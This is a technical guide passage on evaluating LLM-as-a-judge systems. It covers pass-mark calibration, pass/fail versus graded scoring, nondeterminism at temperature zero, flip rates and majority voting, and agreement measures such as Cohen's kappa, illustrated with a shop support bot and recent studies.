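A pass mark that works for one judge can be useless for another. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 judge configurations with workers who had rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. On the 1-to-9 scale, 7 meant that an answer was just good enough to use without edits. With 7 as the pass mark, the workers accepted 61.1% of the answers, while Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 3.0% of the same answers and a Llama model accepted 97.9%.

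Most of these judges' rankings agreed somewhat with the workers', so a test of ranking alone would have missed the problem. Matching the workers' average score isn't enough either. GPT-OSS-120B's average was only 0.12 points above the workers', but the model accepted 78.4% of the answers because so many of its scores were close to the pass mark.

The usual remedy is calibration, adjusting a judge's scores to fit human ratings. When Lyu and Thompson calibrated the judges to predict the workers' average ratings, a pass mark of 7 still gave acceptance rates that were off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating the probability of acceptance directly reduced the error to at most 0.1 points, but a constant that ignored the judge did about as well. A judge can have the right pass rate and still pass the wrong answers, so the team also needs to check sensitivity and specificity. Each answer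 had only one worker's rating, so some of the disagreement may come from the workers.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found a similar pattern in school essays. Twelve judges correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Calibration helped more here, cutting the highest share of false fails at a pass mark from 56% to 10%.

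Upgrading to a new version of the same model can also move the scores. All five of Sunkavalli's version comparisons showed a shift, the largest being 133 points. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, show why the right response depends on what has changed:

- If all scores have moved up or down but kept their order, the team can recalibrate. Qwen 3.6 was mostly a case of this, scoring research proposals somewhat more generously than Qwen 3.5.
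- If the items have changed order, no adjustment to the threshold will restore the old verdicts. The team has to score everything again with the new judge.
- If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, it shouldn't be used for that test. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals one score, while still writing a specific justification for each.

Mistral's scores spread out somewhat when the researchers reworded the prompt, and the same model still distinguished good from bad in code reviews. A new rubric can therefore invalidate a threshold just as a new model can. According to *Dear Algo* (2026), validation applies to the complete instrument, which includes the model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings and threshold. If the shop changes any of these, it should rescore its labelled replies and recompute the costs before trusting the old pass mark.

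### Pass or fail, or a score?

Given these problems, a team might prefer to ask the judge for a pass or fail. *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (hamel.dev, 2025) favors binary labels because annotators disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and they often choose a middle score to avoid a hard decision. A binary label forces them to decide what counts as bad. To track gradual progress, the guide suggests using several binary checks, such as one for each of five expected facts in a reply.

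The experimental evidence for asking judges for a direct pass or fail is weaker than it first looks. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared three LLM judges with human experts on detailed criteria for research reports. Agreement, measured by macro F1 (performance averaged across the labels, where 1 means no errors), was 0.72–0.76 with two labels and 0.53–0.57 with three. But the judges gave three-way verdicts in both cases, and the researchers later changed "partially satisfied" to "not satisfied" to get two labels. Merging two labels removes every disagreement between them, so some improvement was guaranteed. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) also found judges more robust on yes/no tasks than on 1–6 scoring, but the tasks themselves differed. Neither study compares a direct pass or fail with a well-chosen threshold on the same outputs.

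A judge asked only for pass or fail still applies a threshold, but the tester can't see or adjust it. Its verdicts give only one point on the ROC curve. If the team decides that false passes matter more than it had thought, it must rewrite the rubric and test the judge again. With graded scores, it could raise the threshold and recompute the weighted error rate from the scores it already has.

Graded scores also preserve information. If the bot's average falls from 0.95 to 0.8, a trend chart shows the decline even if every reply passes at 0.7. A score can also give partial credit to a reply that states the return period but omits the condition that goods be unused. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues for a probability-weighted score like G-Eval's, because two replies can have the same most likely score but quite different probabilities across the possible scores.

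The choice of scale somewhat affects how useful the scores are. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six models rated 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the two groups, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 for 0–5, 0.840 for 0–100 and 0.805 for 0–10. This is a modest argument for 0–5. However, 0–10 did best on the MT-Bench items, and raters could use fractions on every scale, so the study doesn't show that fewer steps are better.

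A graded score also allows two thresholds, with a person reading the replies in between. In the shop's example, the judge could pass replies that score at least 0.9, fail those below 0.5 and send the other 41 to a reviewer. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, one false pass and two false fails remain. With a false pass costing 10, this beats a single threshold of 0.9 if reading a reply costs less than about three-quarters of a false fail. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) similarly sets a limit on the judge's uncertainty, using human-labelled examples to cap the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives. When uncertainty exceeds the limit, the judge searches the web, and if that fails, a person decides.

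A direct pass or fail seems the better starting point for a blocking gate on the return period, because intermediate scores aren't useful for that requirement. Graded scores make more sense for qualities such as clarity and for nightly runs.

### How an average hides a fatal failure

In the earlier `g-eval` example, high scores for tone and clarity hid a wrong return period. With equal weights, a reply that scores 0 on one criterion and 1 on all the others averages 0.75 if there are four criteria and 0.9 if there are ten. It would pass at a mark of 0.7 with four criteria, and at 0.9 with ten. Each extra criterion that the bot easily satisfies, such as politeness, makes the test more lenient about the return period.

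Giving the return period more weight helps only up to a point. If it has a weight of 5 and the other criteria add up to 15, a reply that gets only the return period wrong still scores 0.75. *ResearchRubrics* uses weights like these, with about 26 criteria per task, and separates mandatory criteria from optional ones. It warns that an overall score of 60% could mean either dangerous gaps in the core requirements or a sound answer that lacks polish.

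A judge asked for one overall verdict may still average the criteria itself. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested pairwise judging with a rule under which one output wins only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. When each output was better on a different criterion, the rule gave no winner. Six open-weight judges, running without reasoning, handled the clear cases correctly but still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts. They often favored the output that was better on more criteria, though the rubric didn't instruct them to. A rubric for the support bot should therefore state that a wrong return period fails the reply, however good the rest of it is.

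As before, the remedy is a separate assertion for each mandatory criterion. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a deployment gate for caregiving AI, scores several dimensions from 0 to 3, but some conditions cause automatic failure whatever the scores. The shop could likewise make a wrong return period or an invented fee an automatic failure, and average only the scores for tone and clarity. It should also grade each criterion in a separate call. When a judge scores several criteria at once, a good overall impression can raise all the scores, and Sunkavalli found that separate calls halved this effect.

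False fails add up across mandatory criteria, just as they do across repeated runs. If a judge has 95% specificity on each of five criteria and its errors are independent, it will wrongly fail about 23% of good replies. The shop should keep the mandatory list short and count false fails for the whole set of checks as well as for each one.

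## Does the same judge give the same verdict twice?

Some false fails appear in one run and disappear in the next, even though nobody has changed the bot, the rubric or the threshold. To measure this, a tester sends one saved reply to the judge many times and counts the passes and fails.

### Flip rate

The flip rate is the share of runs that depart from the majority verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict ÷ all runs)

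Suppose the shop's bot replies, "You have about a month," and the judge grades this reply 50 times, passing it 43 times and failing it 7 times. The flip rate is then 1 − 43/50, or 14%. With only two possible verdicts, the flip rate can't exceed 50%, where the judge's verdict is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

Some researchers instead count how many pairs of runs disagree, which gives a larger number for the same behavior. If nine of ten runs pass a reply and one fails it, the flip rate is 10%. But the ten runs form 45 pairs, and nine of those contain one pass and one fail, so 20% of pairs disagree.

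### Why temperature zero is not enough

The temperature setting controls how random a model's choice of each token is. At a temperature of 1, a judge that gives "fail" a probability of 14% will write "fail" in about 14% of runs. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which should make its verdict repeatable, but the same prompt can still produce different verdicts. Anthropic's *Method*, a page of documentation for one of its programming libraries, says that results at a temperature of 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic".

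The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect a sum. A computer that kept only three significant digits would round 1,000 plus 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would round 1,000 plus 8 to 1,010. A language model computes many long sums for every token, with far smaller rounding errors.

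This causes problems only because the order can change. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches to save time. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the code running on the graphics chips decides how to split up a long sum based on the size of its input, so the same request can have its numbers added in a different order in a different batch. The tiny differences then pass from layer to layer and can eventually change a token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the computation may be repeatable for a given batch, but a customer's request lands in a different batch each time.

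The best evidence for this cause comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The lab attributes the inconsistent results of nearly all model services mainly to changes in server load, and therefore in batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the lab's test, as summarized in course slides from UNC Charlotte, one prompt run 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs. After the lab rewrote the code to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same fix to SGLang, a program for serving open-weight models. Teams can therefore get repeatable verdicts if they host their own judge; otherwise, they depend on what their provider offers.

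Caching can also change the arithmetic. Many servers store the computation for the start of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way, as judge prompts with a shared rubric often do. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolated this effect by sending each request alone, so batches could not vary. Results still differed depending on whether the server reused stored computation.

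Rounding changes a token only when two candidates are almost tied, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found significant variation for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly any near 0 or 1. A judge should therefore fail "You have 14 days" every time but may give different verdicts on "about a month". If the judge writes its reasoning first, though, one changed word early on can change the verdict.

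Other possible causes have not been confirmed for LLM judges. Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Requests that share a batch may compete for the same experts, so one customer's request could affect where another's tokens go. Providers also spread requests over different generations of hardware. Ayyagari lists both as possible reasons for unstable verdicts, along with batch-dependent rounding, but could not test any of them because commercial providers don't disclose how they handle requests.

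Fixing the model version doesn't remove these causes, because a provider can change its hardware or serving code without changing the version name. The model provider Cohere lets users set a seed, a number that makes random choices repeatable, but warns that "under-the-hood updates" may invalidate it. If the tester names a model without fixing the version, a model update can also change verdicts from one day to the next.

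Temperature zero isn't always available either. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, states that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the temperature setting and that it "will be ignored". A test file can therefore set the temperature to zero with no effect on the judge.

### Ten runs at temperature zero

Ayyagari measured how much variation remains in practice. Four judges compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer, using 500 prompts from the benchmark Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2. They also scored single answers to MT-Bench questions. Ayyagari kept the answers fixed, set the temperature to zero and ran every judgment ten times. The table gives the share of pairs of runs that disagreed, averaged over all comparisons.

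| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The steadiest and least steady judges differ so much that a team can't assume its own judge has a typical rate. Haiku's result may be partly an artifact, because Ayyagari did not prevent the provider from returning stored answers, which would make a judge look steadier than it is. All these rates are therefore lower bounds.

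The disagreement was concentrated in a minority of comparisons. Gemini, the principal judge, never changed its verdict in 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. In the other 12.5%, about 40% of pairs of runs disagreed, and half of these comparisons split 7–3 or closer. The average disagreement rate of 5% therefore describes almost none of the individual comparisons.

Gemini's overall rankings were much steadier than its individual verdicts. On both pairwise benchmarks, its top one, top three and top five contained the same models in every run, although two nearly tied Llama models swapped places in four of ten runs on AlpacaEval 2. Sonnet 4.5's rankings were less steady, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the run pairs. Random flips partly cancel out over hundreds of verdicts, which should also steady the shop's pass rate, but this doesn't help a gate that blocks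 a release after any single failure.

### Close pairs and reversed pairs

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) deliberately chose 29 pairs of answers that were hard to judge because both answers were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Two small, older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at a temperature of 1. The mean flip rate, by the majority definition, was 13.6%. The medians were only 4% and 6%, because a few pairs were very unstable. One pair reached 56%, and a rate above 50% was possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

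At temperature zero, with ten runs per pair, the mean flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers. But the study shuffled the order of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini in particular tended to favor the first one. Some of the flips may therefore have come from the changed order, and those would not occur in a test that sends an identical prompt every time.

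*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers. Its test suite, SAGE, checks judges without human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. If the judge prefers answer A when A comes first, it should still prefer A when A comes second.

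When six models of very different strength wrote the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself on 7.2% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 14.3%. When one model wrote all six answers, which made them closer in quality, the figures rose to 25.0% and 43.6%. Changing the temperature had little effect, which suggests that much of the inconsistency came from the order of the answers rather than from chance. When different human annotators judged the two orders, they contradicted each other on 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones.

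SAGE also counts how many verdicts would have to change for a judge's preferences to form a coherent ranking. On 599 questions with known answers, judges that contradicted themselves more generally made more errors (rank correlation 0.88). SAGE is therefore a useful screen when a team has no labels. However, a judge that always chose the longer answer would get a perfect score, because ranking by length gives the same result whatever order the answers are shown in.

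### Repeated pass/fail verdicts

The flip rates above can't be used as estimates for the shop's pass/fail tests, because these studies mostly compare pairs. A pass/fail test has no second answer whose position could matter. It also has a written rule, while a judge choosing between two good answers may have little to go on. Feng and colleagues measured how often judges' pairwise choices agreed with their own separate scores, and even the most consistent judge, GPT-5-Chat, agreed in only 77.7% of easier comparisons and 41.5% of harder ones. Flips in pass/fail tests probably also concentrate in close cases, because nearly tied tokens can change the verdict in either format.

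In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) studied a task closer to a pass/fail test. They had three open-weight models label news summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their source articles, and repeated the whole set three times with the same settings. They measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3, where 1 is perfect agreement. If a judge fails about half of the summaries, an alpha of 0.79 means that two runs disagree on about 11% of them, and 0.33 means about 34%. Even the best judge's disagreement is far from negligible, though these models date from 2025 or earlier and the runs used random sampling.

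Graded scores also vary, but a changed score doesn't always change the verdict. In Yagubyan's pointwise runs at temperature 1, scores for the same answer typically varied by about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. A reply that gets 6 in some runs and 7 in others passes or fails by chance if the threshold is 7, but always passes if the threshold is 5. On MT-Bench at temperature 0, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its score at least once in ten runs for 11.4% of answers to opening questions. Because its scores were clustered near the top of the scale, few of those changes would have crossed a typical threshold.

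Ayyagari's MT-Bench results also suggest that verdicts are steadier when the judge has the information it needs. Judges' scores varied about twice as much on follow-up questions that referred to an earlier answer they could not see. A rubric that omits the shop's return policy also leaves the judge without information it needs, and the team can add the policy without changing models.

### One percent in a suite of 200

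Even a very low flip rate matters when a gate contains many tests. Suppose the shop has 200 tests, the bot's replies are all good, and the judge wrongly fails each one at random in 1% of runs. The chance that all 200 pass is 0.99^200, or about 13%. A gate that requires every test to pass would therefore block the release in about 87% of runs. To reduce false blocks to 5% of runs, the judge's random error rate would have to fall to about one in 3,900 per test.

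The whole suite is then flaky, with about two failures per run, usually in different tests. Developers soon learn to rerun the suite until it passes, and may do the same when the bot has a real fault.

The calculation gives every test the same error rate, which the evidence above makes unlikely. If instead 196 tests never flip and four borderline ones fail half the time, the average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one failure rises to 94%. This case is easier to fix because the same four tests keep failing. The developer can read the replies in those tests and clarify the rubric, for example by stating that "about a month" does not count as giving the return period.

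Finding flaky tests takes many runs. A test that fails at random 5% of the time will pass ten times in a row about 60% of the time, so ten matching verdicts are weak evidence of stability. A nightly run can collect more verdicts gradually if it saves the bot's replies and sends the same ones to the judge again, with the tool's own cache turned off.

### Majority voting

The usual remedy for random errors is to judge each reply several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose each run is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong if exactly two runs are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

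error of the majority = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

If each run has an independent 10% chance of error, the majority verdict of three runs is wrong with probability 3 × 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.001 = 0.028, or 2.8%. Five runs reduce this to about 0.9%. In a suite of 200 tests, each with a 1% random error rate, using the majority verdict of three runs per test reduces the chance of any false fail from 87% to about 6%.

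A majority vote over three runs takes fewer than three calls on average. If the first two runs agree, the third can't change the result, so the judge has to run a third time only when the first two disagree. With an error rate of 10%, that happens for 18% of replies.

Voting helps much less with borderline replies. If the judge passes a reply in half of its runs, a majority vote over three runs also passes it half the time, and so does a majority vote over 101. In the version of the suite with four tests that each pass half the time, voting leaves the chance that at least one of them fails at 94%.

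Yagubyan's results show the same limit. A single run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. The formula predicts that three votes would match that majority about 95% of the time if every pair had the average flip rate of 13.6%, but three votes reached only 90%, and it took 11 to reach 95%. The less stable pairs needed 15 votes to reach 90%, and for the hardest ones even 50 votes were not enough to reach 95%. A team will usually gain more by rewriting a vague rubric than by paying for dozens of votes with it.

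The formula also requires the runs to be independent. If three calls return the same cached response, they count as one vote. At temperature zero, the judge does nearly the same calculation each time, so most repeats will agree and voting will change few verdicts.

Haldar and Hockenmaier tested voting on their summaries, measuring accuracy as the average of sensitivity and specificity. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen. They also report that accuracy fell when they turned off sampling by setting the temperature to zero, but the drop was only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than one standard deviation of the single-run results. Their data therefore support voting more strongly than they support avoiding temperature zero.

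### Errors that repeat

Qwen's gain was small because most of its errors were not random. After voting, it still got about one summary in five wrong. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every summary, three votes would have cut its error rate from about 21% to 11%.

Suppose the shop's judge misreads the rubric and fails the correct reply "thirty days from the day it arrives" in 90% of runs. By the same formula, a majority vote of three runs will fail it 97.2% of the time. Voting makes the judge's usual verdict more frequent, even when that verdict is wrong.

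Sunkavalli found that judges differed greatly in how severely they scored essays. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero removed much of the run-to-run variation, but each of the 11 judges' average scores changed by no more than 9 points on a 1,000-point scale. Sunkavalli writes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate", meaning that repeated runs make a judge's average more precise without correcting its severity.

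*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) repeated pairwise judgments three to five times at temperature zero. Of 16 judges, the small model Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It also had the strongest bias toward an answer's position, and its Cohen's kappa was only 0.289 on a harder benchmark with objectively correct answers. A team choosing a judge by repeatability alone would therefore have picked this model. Repeated runs of one model share its misunderstandings, whereas a panel of different models may outvote an error that only one of them makes.

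### Why retrying only failures favors passing

Many teams handle flaky tests by rerunning only those that failed and accepting a pass on any attempt. Reruns can therefore change verdicts only from fail to pass.

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%, and its errors are random and independent. The table compares a single run, up to two retries after a fail, and a majority vote over three runs.

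| Rule | Bad reply passes | Good reply fails |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 25% | 5% |
| Retry a fail up to twice | 58% | 0.01% |
| Majority of three | 16% | 0.7% |

With retries, a reply fails only if all three runs fail it. This almost eliminates false fails, but more than half of the bad replies now pass, because the judge fails a bad reply in all three runs only 42% of the time. Majority voting reduces both kinds of error because it treats passes and fails alike.

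The bias is worse if the retry also runs the bot again. If the bot gives the wrong return period in one reply out of ten and the judge never errs, a single run catches the fault 10% of the time. With two retries, the test fails only if the bot makes the mistake three times in a row, which happens once in 1,000 tests. The retries discard correct verdicts about replies that customers could receive.

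A team that wants repeated runs should therefore choose the number of runs and the rule for combining their verdicts before it sees any of them, and apply both to every test. To reduce the judge's noise, it should judge the same saved reply each time. It should also keep all the verdicts so that it can see which tests split often. Retrying a call that timed out or returned broken JSON doesn't cause this bias, as long as the team decides to retry without looking at the verdict.

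## How often is the verdict correct?

Repeated runs can show that a judge usually fails the reply "thirty days from the day it arrives", but not that the reply is correct. The tester has to establish that by comparing the judge's verdicts with a standard that doesn't come from the judge.

### Three standards of correctness

The shop could use an expert's label, such as the support manager's own verdict after reading a reply. It could use a checkable fact, such as the number of days the policy gives. The policy gives 30, so a reply that gives 14 is wrong. Or it could use typical users' preferences, by asking customers which of two replies they like better.

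These standards can conflict. The reply "You have 30 days to return it" matches the policy, but the manager might fail it for leaving out that the goods must be unused, and customers might prefer a warm reply that wrongly promises 60 days. Because a judge's accuracy can vary widely between standards, an accuracy figure means little unless the standard is given.

### Why raw agreement can mislead

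The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of outputs on which the judge's verdict matches the standard. Suppose the manager labels 190 replies good and 10 bad. A judge that passes all 200 agrees with her on 190, or 95%, but catches none of the bad ones.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

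Chance agreement depends on how often each rater gives each verdict. The manager passes 95% of the replies and the judge passes 100%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass a reply 0.95 × 1 = 95% of the time and both would fail one 0.05 × 0 = 0% of the time, so chance agreement is 95%. Their actual agreement is also 95%, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.95) ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 0, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

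Another judge might fail 8 of the 10 bad replies and wrongly fail 8 of the 190 good ones. It also agrees with the manager on 190 replies, so raw agreement is the same for this useful judge as for the useless one. But this judge passes only 92% of the replies, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.878, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.878) ÷ (1 − 0.878) = 0.59.

Kappa has weaknesses too. It doesn't distinguish false passes from false fails, and it changes with the share of bad replies. The useful judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of about 96%. If half of the replies were bad and those two rates stayed the same, its kappa would rise from 0.59 to about 0.76.

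### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues used kappa to compare 21 judges from nine providers. In March and April 2026 they carried out 118 runs with about 541,000 judgments, all at temperature zero. Besides agreement, they measured repeatability and bias toward an answer's position or length. The judges compared pairs of answers from three benchmarks:

- MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons in which expert raters had chosen the answer they preferred or declared a tie.
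- JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs, on subjects such as mathematics and coding, with labels for objective correctness.
- RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs in which the benchmark marks one answer as the better one.

The table gives raw agreement and kappa for seven of the judges.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9%, 0.511 | 96.4%, 0.841 | 95.6%, 0.898 |
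| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8%, 0.489 | 95.6%, 0.875 | 94.3%, 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1%, 0.465 | 66.4%, 0.283 | 89.2%, 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6%, 0.457 | 81.2%, 0.606 | 94.0%, 0.879 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2%, 0.451 | 66.7%, 0.309 | 88.3%, 0.745 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8%, 0.430 | 86.8%, 0.715 | 92.0%, 0.834 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 80.3%, 0.392 | 65.6%, 0.271 | 85.2%, 0.679 |

The kappas of all 21 judges range from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench, so the choice of judge matters much more when one answer is objectively right. Progress between model generations also barely shows on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have kappas of 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457. On JudgeBench, their kappas are 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606.

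A judge's rank on one benchmark poorly predicts its rank on another. Minimax M2.7 rises from 17th on MT-Bench to 5th on JudgeBench, while Llama 3.3 70B falls from 5th to 20th. The paper's abstract gives Llama's fall as 14 places, but the published kappas confirm the 15 given in its results. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rank near the top on all three benchmarks.

Some of these changes in rank mean little. The MT-Bench kappas are so close together that a difference of 0.01 can move a judge several places. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so an agreement rate of 66% has a margin of error of about five points. But Llama's fall is far too large for either explanation. A team that picked it for its MT-Bench rank would have a judge that chooses the correct answer in two out of three JudgeBench pairs, when guessing would get one in two.

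### How much of the "kappa deflation" comes from ties?

Norman and colleagues mainly found that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability on MT-Bench, exceeding kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. They call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, raw agreement is 84.8% and kappa is 0.489, a gap of 36 points.

Chance agreement can't explain a gap that large. The paper puts chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one-third, because raters can choose the first answer, the second or a tie. With 84.8% observed agreement, kappa is (0.848 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333) = 0.77, only 8 points below raw agreement.

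The rest of the gap arises because the two measures cover different comparisons. Exact match, the paper's measure of raw agreement, leaves out every comparison that the human raters called a tie. The chance level of one-third implies that kappa includes them. If so, a kappa of 0.489 means that Opus 4.6 must have agreed with the raters on about 66% of all comparisons. About 19 points of the gap therefore come from excluding ties and about 17 from the correction for chance.

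RewardBench has no ties among its labels, so its reported kappa can be checked against raw agreement. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is one-half, and kappa should be twice the raw agreement minus 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with 93.7% of the labels, which implies a kappa of 0.874, and the paper reports 0.873. On that benchmark, kappa is on average about 10 points lower than raw agreement.

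The example of the judge that passes everything still supports reporting kappa. But the 85% agreement on MT-Bench and the kappa of 0.48 describe different sets of comparisons. If good and bad outputs are equally common in a pass/fail test, which has no ties, the MT-Bench gap greatly overstates how misleading raw agreement is. If bad outputs are rare, the gap between raw agreement and kappa can exceed 41 points.

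### Pass/fail grading against an examining committee

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge on a real exam with a pass mark of 50 out of 100, rather than on choosing the better of two answers. Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts, must write a legal ruling on a set of facts. Three models wrote rulings under exam conditions, and the official committee marked them. GPT-4o then marked the same rulings, using the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

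| Ruling written by | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee's mark for legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o's mark for legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three rulings and GPT-4o passed all three, so every error was a false pass. Raising the pass mark would not have helped much, because only a mark above 90 would have failed all three. GPT-4o also gave Bielik's ruling, which the committee found incoherent, nearly the same score as the others.

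The judge's scores were much closer to the committee's on language than on legal substance, where the judge made its large errors. It gave each ruling 8 of the 10 points for style and language, and the committee gave 7, 7 and 3. The committee saw that it too could overlook legal errors, because some of the rulings looked professional at first and only a closer look revealed invented or misapplied provisions.

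Three rulings are too few to estimate an error rate. Because all three were bad, the study can't show how often GPT-4o would fail a good one. It also used a single older judge, which marked all the criteria in one call. Still, the result shows that a reference answer and detailed criteria don't guarantee a sound verdict, even when a ruling is far below the pass mark.

### Pass/fail grading against clinicians and researchers

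Judges can also err in the opposite direction. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on training open medical models, includes an audit of 60 synthetic training items, such as exam questions with answers. A clinician rejected 10 items and accepted 50. Two judges scored the same items, and an item failed if it scored −1 or lower on any criterion.

Gemini 3.6 Flash failed 9 of the 10 items the clinician rejected but also 17 of the 50 the clinician accepted, for a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 66%. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, failed 8 of the 10 and 11 of the 50, for a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78%. Most of the items each judge failed were ones the clinician had accepted. A judge that passed all 60 items would have agreed with the clinician more often (83%) than either Gemini (70%) or Gemma (78%), but it would have missed all 10 rejected items.

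The judges were weaker at finding specific faults. Each found only three of the six items in which the clinician saw a factual error, and one of the four with invented content. These counts are small and rest on one clinician's opinion.

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, has far more labels. Its validation set contains 29,511 judgments of whether an answer meets a criterion, each labeled by two to five physicians. *MeditronFO* reports that Gemma-4-31B reached a macro F1 of 0.698 against the physicians' labels, while the physicians scored 0.672 against each other. The judge agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed among themselves, but both scores are far from 1.

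Macro F1 doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient, but comparing judges gives some indication. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, OpenAI's published HealthBench scores for its model gpt-oss-120b were 53.0% overall and 90.6% on the general criteria that physicians had agreed on. When *MeditronFO* ran the same model and graded it with Gemma, the scores were 59.9% and 84.2%. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria specific to one conversation and stricter on general ones, so adding or subtracting a constant can't make their scores comparable. When a third judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, graded the same answers as Gemma, the overall score was 69.3%.

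Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, validated a judge on a more technical task. AI agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch, and a rubric divides each paper into many small pass/fail requirements. The researchers graded attempts at five papers by hand and treated these grades as correct. The judge built on o3-mini reached an F1 score of 0.83, while random verdicts scored 0.49. The much more expensive o1 reached 0.84, and GPT-4o reached 0.73.

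Accuracy depended on the type of requirement. The o3-mini judge scored 0.94 when checking whether results matched the paper, 0.82 for whether the code had run as required, and 0.72 for whether the code was a correct implementation. The published averages combine passes and fails, so they don't show which kind of error was more common. Starace and colleagues say the judge is less accurate than an expert, but they assume the expert is always right and don't measure how often two experts agree.

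### When the judge can't do the task itself

Checking an implementation is harder than comparing two results because the judge has to work out what correct code would look like. Similarly, in any test without a reference answer, the judge has to work out the answer itself. Suppose a customer returns an $80 jacket that she bought at 15% off, and the bot promises a refund of $68. The judge has to calculate the refund, and if it gets $65, it will fail a correct reply.

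If the bot leaves out the discount and promises $80, the judge will catch the mistake unless it also leaves out the discount. A judge's mistake can therefore cause a false pass if the bot makes the same mistake, or a false fail if the bot doesn't. Similar models may tend to make the same mistakes, which would make false passes more likely.

Some researchers reply that judging is easier than doing, since people can often recognize a good translation they couldn't have written. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that this may be true but argue that the two abilities are probably related, so a model's weakness at a task is a reason to doubt its judgments of that task. The JudgeBench results fit their view. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did nearly as well as the best judges at predicting preferences on MT-Bench but fell far behind on problems with objectively correct answers.

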